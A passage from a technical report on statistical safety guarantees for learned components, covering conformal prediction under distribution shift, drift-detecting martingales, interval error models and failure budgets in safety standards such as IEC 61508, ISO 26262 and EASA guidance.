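The robust conformal sets were tested on new versions of image collections, which other researchers had built by carefully repeating the original procedures. Ordinary conformal sets contained the true label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of the intended 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage with every method of estimating the radius, and were not much larger.

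A test on nine tabular data sets with artificially shifted inputs is harder to interpret. It used a ball with a fixed radius of 0.01 in chi-squared divergence, which is based on squared differences in likelihood. On five of the data sets, the robust method kept average coverage above its target and the ordinary method did not. But the reported divergences for those five were all outside the ball, with four between 0.02 and 0.05 and one at 3.65. The robust method worked there because the shifts were milder than the worst ones of their size, which the theorem does not guarantee.

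### New kinds of violation

KL divergence becomes infinite if deployment includes anything that was impossible in calibration, as in both examples where reweighting failed in the previous section. Total variation still gives a bound on the miss rate in these cases if developers can put an upper limit on the share of new violations. When 10% of violations happen in snow, the bound is 5% + 10% = 15%, and the detector's actual miss rate was 10.5%. When a revised content policy makes 20% of violations new, the bound is 25%, and the actual rate was 22%.

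Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, also allow for small changes that affect every case, such as camera noise. In their set of possible shifts, a share r of cases can change arbitrarily, and every score can move by up to a distance d. They prove that calibrating for a target error rate lower by r, then moving the threshold by d, gives the worst-case threshold. Setting d to zero gives the total variation bound.

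Suppose noise can lower a violation's score by up to 0.2 standard deviations, and 2% of violations are new. In the bell-curve model, the noise raises the miss rate in the running example from 5% to at most 7.4%, and the new violations raise it further, to at most 9.4%. To keep the miss rate within 5%, developers would calibrate for a 3% miss rate and then lower the threshold by another 0.2 standard deviations, which would double the false-alarm rate to about 20%.

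In theory, developers can calculate d from the largest change in the inputs and a limit on how fast the score can change. Aolaritei and colleagues found this bound very loose, so in their tests on images with added noise and some wrong labels, they used a smaller value that worked. With that value, the sets met the 90% target throughout, while ordinary conformal sets lost more coverage as the noise and label errors increased.

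They also tried many pairs of d and r on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The best pairs reached 90% coverage with about 7 of 182 possible labels per image. The researchers chose those pairs using the new photographs' labels, which developers would not have in advance, and they leave automatic estimation of d and r to future work. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same two corrections to plan safe movements for systems whose surroundings change.

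### Gradual drift

So far, all the calibration cases have come from one distribution. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* drops that assumption and allows cases to depend on one another. Developers give each calibration case a fixed weight between 0 and 1, usually higher for recent cases. The error rate can then exceed its target by at most a weighted average of distances, one for each calibration case. Each is the total variation distance between the distribution of the sequence of scores and its distribution after that case and the new one are swapped. If the cases are independent, this distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two cases.

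That factor of two makes the bound looser than necessary when all calibration cases come from one distribution. With a distance of 0.05, the bound allows almost ten extra percentage points, while the direct argument above allows five.

The bound is more useful when conditions drift. Suppose violations are independent, and the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.0001 from each violation to the next. With 199 equally weighted calibration violations, the miss rate exceeds its target by at most 2.0 percentage points. If the weights fall by 2% with each step into the past, the excess is at most 0.9 points. Using only the latest 19 violations lowers this limit to 0.2 points, but makes the threshold depend heavily on chance.

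Drift again raises the miss rate most when the target is low, because a lower target requires a larger calibration set, in which the oldest violations are further out of date. With the smallest set that each target allows, the same drift can raise the miss rate from a target of 1% to 2%, and from a target of 0.1% to 10.1%.

In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted method stayed close to 90%. According to the paper, the bound is meaningless if the distances are large, but developers need only a rough idea of the drift to choose sensible weights. A rough idea is enough to improve a checker, but a safety guarantee that states a miss rate needs a numerical limit on the drift.

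### Monitoring whole runs under shift

A worst-case bound can also cover whole runs of a system. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) describe a monitor for rules written in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to temporal logic. Each run has a margin, which is positive if the run obeys the rule and larger the more comfortably it does so. The monitor predicts the rest of a run from its beginning and calculates the margin of the predicted run. It then subtracts a worst-case correction based on how far predicted margins exceeded true ones in calibration runs from a simulator. If the result is still positive, the run will obey the rule with at least the chosen probability, provided the shift is within the radius.

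In one example, a simulated F-16 had to stay above 60 feet. The researchers took one flight path and added random noise to the height at each step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment. They estimated that the total variation distance between the prediction errors in calibration and deployment was at most 0.142. To meet their target error rate of 20%, they therefore had to calibrate the monitor for 5.8%. In 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration runs each, the monitor met the target only with this correction. With the same bound on the distance, a monitor corrected this way could not guarantee an error rate below 14.2%, however many calibration runs were used.

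The distance between the prediction errors is much smaller than the distance between the flights. The noise is independent at each of more than 100 steps, so small differences accumulate, and the total variation distance between whole flights is at least 0.46. A radius that large would rule out any useful guarantee at the 20% target. The proof uses only the scores, so developers should measure the shift in the scores.

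Measuring the distance requires runs from deployment, however. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 runs from each distribution to estimate the 0.142. A team with 1,000 complete deployment runs could calibrate on them directly, without a worst-case bound. The researchers say they estimated the distance only to validate their method, and that the radius is a tuning parameter in practice. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to swarms of drones, where the shift may come from a drone that deliberately disobeys its instructions. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues also say that the radius is often not known exactly beforehand.

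### Choosing the radius

The main objection to these guarantees is that nobody knows the radius before deployment. A team that picks a radius of 0.05 because it gives an acceptable result has just replaced uncertainty about the miss rate with uncertainty about the radius.

Past shifts give some evidence of how large the set must be. The total variation distance between two distributions is at least the rise in a model's error rate from one to the other, so the new CIFAR-10 images must be at least about 0.07 from the old ones, and the new ImageNet images at least 0.10. These figures are discouraging because the people who made the new images were trying to avoid any shift. A total variation ball large enough to include the CIFAR-10 shift cannot support a 5% error limit, however low the checker's measured error is.

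A team with a longer record could use the largest shift it has seen. If it has measured 19 past shifts accurately and the next one is exchangeable with them, the next one has at most a 5% chance of being larger than all of them. The team must add that 5% to its other confidence errors. Shifts caused by a new product or group of users are unlikely to be exchangeable with ordinary seasonal changes.

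A team can report the largest radius at which its claim holds, instead of choosing a radius. Suppose tests support a miss rate of at most 1%, and the system is acceptable up to 5%. The claim then holds for shifts up to a total variation distance of 0.04 or a KL divergence of 0.041. The total variation figure is easy to explain to a regulator, because it means that up to 4% of violations can be of entirely new kinds, even if the checker misses every one. If more testing lowers the 1% to 0.1%, the tolerable KL divergence rises to 0.148, but the tolerable total variation distance rises only to 0.049. From the reported radius, the regulator can see what has to be true for the claim to hold, though the radius does not establish that the system is safe.

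Operators can also restrict the conditions in which the system runs. If a car hands control to its driver whenever it detects snow, and it detects 90% of the snowy cases, the share of violations that happen in snow falls from 10% to about 1.1%. The upper bound on the miss rate then falls from 15% to 6.1%.

Sometimes the restriction determines the radius without any deployment data. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box and show it to a human inspector. The box started at a random point in a square 20 centimetres wide, and in deployment the square moved by one centimetre along each axis. The two squares overlap by 90.25%, so the total variation distance between the starting positions is 0.0975. No score can shift by more than that if nothing else changes, ignoring the failed grasps that the researchers left out. Their estimates from the runs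 were 0.051 and 0.076.

No such restriction is available when a planner or an attacker is searching for the checker's mistakes. If the search succeeds every time, it produces only violations that the checker misses. For a checker with a 5% miss rate, this shifts the distribution of violations by at least 0.95 in total variation and at least 3.0 in KL divergence. A ball large enough to include that shift allows a miss rate of 100%.

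## Testing whether the error model holds in a new environment

An interval model remains valid in a new environment if the error rates there still lie within its intervals. Developers can check this before deployment by collecting labelled data there. Once the system is running, they can monitor it for changes.

### Comparing new error rates with old intervals

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine an interval model with such a check. Their method has three steps:

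1. In the original environment, record the system's true states and the network's estimates, and build an interval Markov decision process from them.
2. Use a model checker to find 1 − β, the lowest probability of a safe run that any error rates within the intervals could give.
3. In the new environment, record states and estimates again, and calculate 1 − γ, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals.

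If the new rates lie within the intervals, the safety bound also applies to the new environment, because the model checker has already allowed for those rates. This gives a nested guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the system in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

The third step, which is Bayesian, starts with a Dirichlet distribution for each state, which describes how plausible each possible set of error rates is. The distribution has one parameter for each estimate the network could give. All the parameters start at 1, which makes every set of rates equally plausible, and each new observation adds 1 to the parameter for the estimate the network gave. The method then draws random sets of rates from the updated distribution and counts how many fall within the old intervals.

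Suppose a checker missed 10 of 200 violations in the original environment, so the 95% interval for its miss rate is 2.4% to 9.0%. The table shows what different results in the new environment would imply.

| Misses in the new environment | Probability that the new miss rate lies within the old interval |
|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 97% |
| 20 of 200 | 27% |
| 1 of 20 | 48% |

The first and last rows have the same share of misses, so a low probability can mean either that the error rate has changed or that there is too little new data.

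A high probability also means little if the intervals are wide. An interval from 0% to 100% contains every possible miss rate, but the model checker could not guarantee anything with it. Peper and colleagues found in both of their case studies that wider intervals made the new data more likely to fit but lowered the safety bound.

### Results with and without a shift

In the main experiment, a simulated agent moves across a square area, 12 units wide, towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. A run succeeds if the agent gets within 2 units of the waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barricade. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. They then ran the agent 1,000 times in each test environment. To create a shift, they added a constant offset to the estimates.

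| Environments | Success rate | Reported value of 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|
| Four without a shift | 100% | 65–78% |
| Ten with shifts of 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0% |

The reported values separate the two groups perfectly, but the test left out the difficult cases. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if the 99% confidence interval for its success rate lay entirely outside the model checker's range of 58.4% to 100%. They excluded smaller shifts because they could not classify them conclusively. A drop in the success rate from 100% to 70% would not have counted. The experiment shows that the method can detect a shift that makes the system fail about half the time, but it provides no evidence about milder shifts.

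### All states at once

The reported 65–78% is the median over all tiles, but the guarantee requires every tile's rate to lie within its interval at the same time. Peper and colleagues describe the lowest value for any tile as the conservative choice, but they use the median because tiles with few observations would otherwise dominate the result.

Even the lowest value overstates the probability that the whole model fits. The method updates each tile separately, so the probability that all of them fit is the product of their individual probabilities. With 20 tiles at 78% each, the product is 0.7%, and with 576 it is practically zero. The system may still be safe, because some rates can fall outside their intervals without causing harm, for example in tiles the agent rarely visits. The median may be a useful sign that the environment has changed, but it cannot serve as 1 − γ in the guarantee.

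The original intervals have a similar problem. The algorithm divides the permitted error α among the possible estimates within each state, but not among the states. With α = 5%, the intervals for any one state are all correct with 95% confidence, but an average of up to 29 of the 576 states could have a wrong interval. The paper's theorem assumes that the whole model is correct with 95% confidence, and the proof in the appendix does not show that the algorithm satisfies this assumption.

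Engineers could fix this by also dividing α among the states. The second case study, a version of the mountain car task, has 1,008 states, 11 classes of estimation error and 100 observations per state. At 95% confidence, dividing α this way would widen the interval from about ±14 percentage points to about ±22 for an error class that occurs half the time. The published safety bound for this task is 99.91%, but it applies to starting states close to the goal, with the car moving towards it at or near top speed.

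The safety bounds for the waypoint task are also inconsistent. In a test of tile size at 95% confidence, the bound was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 6.7% with 0.8, 69.5% with 0.75 and 99.98% with 0.5. But the main results, also for half-unit tiles and 95% confidence, give 69.1% from the usual starting point and at most 84.3% from any of the ten starting points listed. The paper does not explain the difference, which may arise because it describes the noise in the original environment in two different ways. The bound can also depend strongly on tile size, since narrowing the tiles from 0.8 to 0.75 units raised it from 6.7% to 69.5%.

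For this system, counting successful runs gives a much stronger result than comparing error rates. Each unshifted environment had 1,000 runs without a failure, which supports a success rate of at least 99.5% with 99% confidence. Comparing error rates is more useful when full runs in the new environment would be dangerous, because testers can collect the network's estimates without letting it steer.

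### A separate error table for each condition

If developers know which conditions the system will face, they can measure the error rates in each beforehand. Watson and colleagues made separate tables of TaxiNet's errors for bright and dark images, and calculated the risk when the lighting changes during a run.

They first summarise 20 steps in each kind of light. For every starting state, the summary contains the probability b of an error, such as leaving the taxiway, and the probabilities A of ending in each of the other states. Two stretches in a row then have the error probability

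b₁ + A₁b₂.

The aircraft can fail in the first stretch, or survive it and fail in the second, starting from wherever the first left it. The next table gives the highest error probability over 40 steps if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
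| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in bright light about tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. Starting in bright light is also safer than starting in the dark, probably because the aircraft can correct a bad starting position before it gets dark. According to Watson and colleagues, an aircraft that starts near the centre line has about a 1% chance of an error in 40 bright steps, but roughly a 30% chance in 20 dark ones.

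When the order of conditions is unknown in advance, they prove a more general bound. It requires a set of possible starting conditions such that any stretch starting in the set fails with probability at most ε and, if it doesn't fail, ends in the set. Any sequence of k stretches then fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright stretches alone, they found such a set with ε = 1%, which limits the failure probability over five stretches to 4.9%. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, ε is 30.6% and the five-stretch limit is 84%.

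They also applied the method to a simulated race car. Its error probability was 33.8% on a track of four left turns, 6.9% on four right turns and zero on four straight segments. These results suggest which tracks to avoid until the car is better at left turns. Watson and colleagues advise treating the numbers themselves with caution because the models are very simple.

The calculations treat the measured tables as exact, so they give no confidence level. They also cover only conditions that someone has measured, so tables for bright light and darkness don't give the error rates in fog. Handling gradual changes in conditions would require extending the method, which the researchers leave to future work.

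### Betting against exchangeability

The environment can still change after all these tests. A monitor can look for changes during operation with a conformal test martingale, which checks whether new cases are still exchangeable with earlier ones. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses this method to decide when a model needs retraining. It works as follows:

1. Give each new case a score for how unusual it is. If the score depends only on the input, the monitor needs no labels.
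2. Calculate the case's p-value, which is the share of all cases so far, including the new one, that score at least as high. Break ties at random.
3. Start with a wealth of 1 and bet on each p-value before seeing it. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The bet must multiply the wealth by 1 on average in that case.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

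While nothing changes, the wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the monitor runs. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated every day on new data, would almost certainly give a false alarm eventually.

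Suppose the bet doubles the wealth whenever a case is among the most unusual 10% and multiplies it by 8/9 otherwise. The average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If a shift raises the share of such cases to 30%, the wealth typically grows by about 13% per case and reaches 20 after about 24 cases. If the share rises only to 14%, the wealth tends to shrink and may never trigger the alarm. Developers rarely know the size of a shift in advance, so they often combine several bets, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* notes.

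### How long detection takes

The wealth tends to shrink while nothing changes. With the bet above, it typically falls to about 10⁻¹⁶ after 1,000 ordinary cases. If the shift to 30% begins then, the wealth first has to recover from these losses, so the alarm takes about 316 cases instead of 24. Over those 316 cases, a checker whose miss rate has risen to 17% would let through about one violation on average if the violation rate is 2%.

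*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that existing methods of this kind are not optimal and gives examples with long detection delays. In earlier tests, *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) found that, at the same level of false alarms, the method's average delays were similar to those of detectors that had imprecise information about the data before and after the change. Those averages cover only the changes tested, so they don't rule out long delays for other changes.

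One remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The monitor then limits how often false alarms occur on average, but no longer limits the chance of ever giving one. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 cases before a false alarm. With that threshold, the monitor takes about 73 cases to detect the shift in the example.

### What an alarm proves

An alarm is evidence that the cases are no longer exchangeable, but the checker may be working as well as before. A pedestrian detector moved to a sunnier region might trigger an alarm even though its miss rate has fallen. Consecutive video frames can also trigger an alarm when nothing has changed, because they depend on one another.

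The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the miss rate is unchanged. After a change of content policy, for example, the miss rate can rise while the checker's answers stay the same, so a monitor without labels could not detect the rise. The method also tests the stream of cases as a whole, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* points out, so one dangerous image of snow would probably not trigger an alarm. Operators still need a separate rule for such inputs, and new labels to measure the miss rate.

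*WATCH* (2025) builds martingales from weighted p-values, which can allow for a shift that developers have corrected by reweighting. If they expect more night driving and weight the calibration cases accordingly, the extra night images should not cause an alarm, but snow still could. An alarm may also mean that the weights are wrong.

### Each revision uses up some of the confidence

After an alarm, developers may retrain the checker or change its threshold, and the new version needs its own test. By the union bound, the chance of at least one false result over the system's life is at most the sum of the chances for each test. The table compares three ways of setting the permitted chance of a false result for each test when every revision must show a miss rate of at most 1%.

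| Permitted error for each revision | Violations needed without a miss, first revision | Violations needed without a miss, tenth revision | Limit on the chance of any false bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 299 | 299 | 50% after ten revisions |
| 0.5% every time | 528 | 528 | 5% after ten revisions |
| 2.5%, then half as much each time | 368 | 988 | 5% after any number |

Equal shares need fewer violations in total over ten revisions, but developers have to fix the number of revisions in advance. In every case, each revision needs new violations.

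*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) proves a lifetime bound for monitoring rules that an AI component can propose to change. One such rule might require staff to respond to a patient's low-oxygen alert within a set time. A separate program, the governor, first checks that the proposed rule keeps the parts its designers protected. It then collects new outcomes and activates the rule only if a lower confidence bound on the success rate is high enough.

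The designers fix a total error budget δ for the system's life, and the governor assigns part of it to each revision before any test outcomes arrive. The probability that the governor ever activates a rule whose average success probability during the test was too low is then at most δ, however the AI component chooses its proposals. A drift alarm lets the governor consider a proposal but does not count as evidence for it, so a false alarm cannot activate a bad rule by itself. The proof covers one candidate for each active rule, and further attempts would need their own share of the budget.

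The governor checks the bound after every new outcome, so it also has to divide each revision's budget among all possible sample sizes. Lanotte gives sample size q a share of 6/(π²q²), and these shares add up to 1. With a required success rate of 90% and a budget of 1.25%, this method needs 928 outcomes without a failure, while a single binomial test of fixed size would need 42. In a simulation with a true success rate of 98%, the method needed a median of 1,461 outcomes. An exact binomial test with the budget divided the same way needed 240, but that test requires independent outcomes with a constant success rate, and Lanotte's bound does not.

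Good overall results can hide failures in a small group, as with the disputed surgical videos, so the governor requires a separate bound for the protected cases. If these make up 1% of the total, it would need 92,800 outcomes on average to collect 928 of them.

A rule that passes the test may still fail after activation. Lanotte points out that two environments can produce identical data until activation and differ afterwards. Any claim about later cases therefore depends on conditions staying stable, and a monitor can detect that they haven't only after some further cases have passed.

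## Failure budgets for learned components in safety standards

The methods described so far start from test data and end with a limit on a miss rate or on a whole system's failures. Safety engineers usually work in the opposite direction. They decide how often a particular kind of accident may happen, divide that failure budget among the system's parts, and check whether each part stays within its share.

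### Dividing a limit with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures can combine to cause an accident. Suppose a self-driving car could hit a pedestrian either because its brakes fail or because it doesn't try to brake. These two causes meet at an OR gate, where engineers add the rates. The car doesn't try to brake if its learned detector misses the pedestrian and a separate radar system also fails to react. Those two failures meet at an AND gate, where engineers multiply the frequency of dangerous situations by the probabilities of both failures. The sum is always a valid upper limit, by the union bound, but the product is right only if the detector and the radar fail independently.

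Engineers count failures per hour for a computer that runs all the time, because it can break down at any moment. An airbag matters only in a crash, so they measure its probability of failure on demand, which is the share of crashes in which it fails. A checker's miss rate is also a probability of failure on demand, where each violation is a demand.

Engineers convert a detector's miss rate into an hourly rate by multiplying it by the number of dangerous situations per hour. If a dangerous situation arises once in 100 hours, a pedestrian detector with a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ misses 10⁻⁶ pedestrians per hour. In a city centre where one arises every hour, it misses 10⁻⁴ per hour. The hourly rate therefore depends on where the car drives as well as on the detector.

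### From an hourly limit to a miss rate

Suppose accidents caused by missed pedestrians may happen at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or once in ten million hours. A dangerous situation arises once in 100 hours, and the radar fails to react in 10% of them. The detector's miss rate m then has to satisfy

10⁻² × m × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁷,

so m can be at most 10⁻⁴. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 dangerous situations without a miss. On the road, one car would need about 3 million hours, or 340 years, to meet that many. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would need four months, and someone would still have to find every pedestrian that the detector missed.

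The budget may also have to cover other causes of failure. If engineers reserve half of it for brake failures, the permitted miss rate halves to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the test needs about 60,000 situations.

The limit of 10⁻⁴ applies to a whole dangerous situation, which may last many camera frames. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian only if the detector misses them in four frames in a row. If misses are independent from frame to frame, a miss rate of 10% per frame is low enough, because 0.1⁴ is 10⁻⁴. Testers could support that figure with 29 independent frames. But if the detector misses the same pedestrians in every frame, it misses 10% of pedestrians altogether, and the accident rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times the hourly limit. Even if most misses last only one frame, the limit allows the detector to miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 in every frame.

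The radar must also fail in no more than 10% of the situations that the detector misses. If heavy rain affects both, the radar might fail in half of those situations, even though it fails in only 10% overall. The accident rate would then be 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The detector's miss rate would have to fall to 2 × 10⁻⁵ to meet the limit again, which takes about 150,000 situations to show. If the radar always fails when the detector does, it provides no protection, and the detector's miss rate can be at most 10⁻⁵.

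Testing whether the detector and radar fail together takes about as many dangerous situations as testing the combined system directly. To show that the radar fails in at most 10% of the situations that the detector misses, testers need at least 29 such situations. A detector with a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ misses one in every 10,000 dangerous situations, so collecting 29 misses takes about 290,000 situations. Testing the detector and radar together against their combined limit of 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000. Assuming independence therefore saves testing only if there is other evidence for it, such as the different physics of cameras and radar.

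### The numeric targets

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The first numeric column below applies to safety functions needed at most once a year, and the second to functions needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
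| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns give the same level for a function needed about once in 10,000 hours, or roughly once a year. The pedestrian detector has to act about once in 100 hours, a hundred times as often. Its miss rate of 10⁻⁴ is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in the first column. It therefore misses about 10⁻⁶ pedestrians per hour, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in the second column. A vendor who quoted the first column would overstate the detector's reliability by two levels.

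ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D. For large aeroplanes, the European Union's AMC 25.1309 guidance sets limits according to how serious a failure's effect would be.

| Framework | Category | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| AMC 25.1309 | Major | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
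| AMC 25.1309 | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour |
| AMC 25.1309 | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |

### Why a classifier's error rate has no obvious place

Engineers apply these numbers mainly to random hardware failures, such as a worn relay or a damaged memory chip. The ISO 26262 limits in the table cover only such failures. For software, the standards require a careful development process, with more reviews and tests at higher safety levels. A programmer who follows the process for ASIL D does not have to show that the program fails less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour.

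Software doesn't wear out, so safety standards treat its failures as systematic. The usual definition appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove it. For example, a program that divides by zero on a certain input will do so every time until someone corrects the code.

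By this definition, a detector's misses are systematic failures. A detector that misses a pedestrian in a grey coat will usually miss them again when given the same image, and only a change such as retraining can prevent it. But engineers can't trace the miss to a faulty line of code, and nobody expects retraining to remove every miss. Testers can also measure how often misses occur, because pedestrians in grey coats turn up unpredictably.

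A learned component's error rate is a number like those in the standards' tables, but the hardware budget excludes it and the software process sets no limit for it. A car's computer could meet the hardware limit for ASIL D even if the detector running on it missed one pedestrian in twenty.

### Standards for road vehicles and other products

Several newer documents cover errors of this kind, but none sets a general limit on a classifier's error rate. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that a vehicle can cause when nothing in it has broken, including harm from poor perception. It requires developers to choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and set matching validation targets, such as a number of hours to drive without a particular event. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles, with developers deriving the safety requirements for an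 AI component from those for the vehicle. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires measurable indicators of safety performance and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe, but it sets no numeric pass mark.

TR 5469 is more explicit about how to set a component's acceptable failure rate. Where developers cannot prove that a core function is correct, it recommends deriving the rate from the goal for the whole system. The size of the test set then follows from that rate and the chosen confidence level, as in the allocation above. It gives detection of people as an example. It also acknowledges that such tests give a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper limit, and that the interval holds if the test data resemble the data in use.

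Two of its other recommendations need care. One is to include more examples of rare but serious events in the data, in proportion to their risk. Testers then have to reweight the results before comparing them with a budget. The other is to use simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulated tests can put an upper bound on how often two networks fail together, but they can't show that it never happens, and establishing even a bound may take hundreds of thousands of cases.

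TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, so some learned checkers may have no accepted route to approval, however low their measured miss rate is.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 will succeed a technical report that provides guidance but no requirements. It will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in development in April 2026, when the comment period closed for a committee draft of the examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

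### Aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in 2025. They cover AI that assists people or works with them as a team. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

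EASA bases this rulemaking on Issue 02 of its machine learning guidance, according to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The guidance calls for quantifiable bounds on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. The acceptable error rate depends on each system's safety assessment. EASA has also proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

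European and American industry groups are writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. That is six months later than the target in the committee's presentation to American regulators, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

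The draft described in that presentation covers only models that are trained on labelled data before deployment and do not learn afterwards. It also excludes uses above assurance level C, the level that normally applies when a failure would be major rather than hazardous or catastrophic. In the table above, the limit for a major failure is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, ten thousand times the limit for a catastrophic one.

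The slides describe the safety of a learned component in two ways. The first equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of some error. The second treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The two are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets a stated error limit, but the slides don't give one.

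### From a crash budget to a miss rate per frame

A safety argument for a whole vehicle may include both a crash rate and a detector's accuracy without connecting them. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an earlier safety-case template. The template contains claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but no explanation of how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

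Their own method starts from a limit on crashes caused by perception errors. Engineers first divide this limit among dangerous situations, such as approaching a stopped car or turning left in front of traffic. For each situation, they multiply three numbers:

- how often the situation occurs
- the probability that the detector makes a dangerous sequence of errors in it
- the probability that such a sequence causes a crash.

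They then split the second number by viewing conditions and express it in terms of the error rate on single frames. Errors that cannot cause a crash, such as missing a distant parked car, don't count.

Salay and colleagues analyze one situation, in which a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The detector uses laser range data and processes ten frames per second. The tracking software drops the stopped car only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and a crash requires the brakes to be off for about another five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames. They cautiously assume that any 14 misses cause a crash, even if the misses are not consecutive.

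| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit from a 99% interval | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting probability of at least 14 misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

The researchers assume one such approach every 500 metres, which gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the crash probability per frame. Because this limit is per frame, its closeness to the 10⁻⁷ in the earlier allocation is misleading. At 36,000 frames per hour, it allows 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in 126 hours of driving. The researchers don't claim that this rate is acceptable, and their cautious assumptions probably overstate it.

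About 89% of the calculated risk comes from crowded scenes, although the measured miss rate was lower there. This is because the sample had only 67 crowded frames, with three misses, so the upper limit on the miss rate is much higher than the measured rate. Salay and colleagues calculated this limit from a normal approximation, which is unreliable for so few misses. The Clopper-Pearson limit is about 15%, which raises the probability of at least 14 misses in crowded scenes from 0.2% to 3.7%. The overall limit would then be one crash in about eight hours. Developers could improve the estimate most by collecting more crowded frames before changing the detector.

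The result depends even more on the assumption that misses are independent. For a limit of 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, the same formulas give a maximum miss rate of about 3.2% per frame. That is not far below the measured 5.2%, because the probability of 14 independent misses in 55 frames falls steeply as the miss rate falls. But if one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind that the detector always misses, those cars alone would cause 0.08 crashes per hour, whatever the miss rate on the others. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a poor assumption for unusual cars and suggest a separate formula for them.

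The budget also has to include situations that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing their share of the budget on an American catalogue of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% is a reasonable starting point only if self-driving cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers.

### An underwater vehicle without a numeric target

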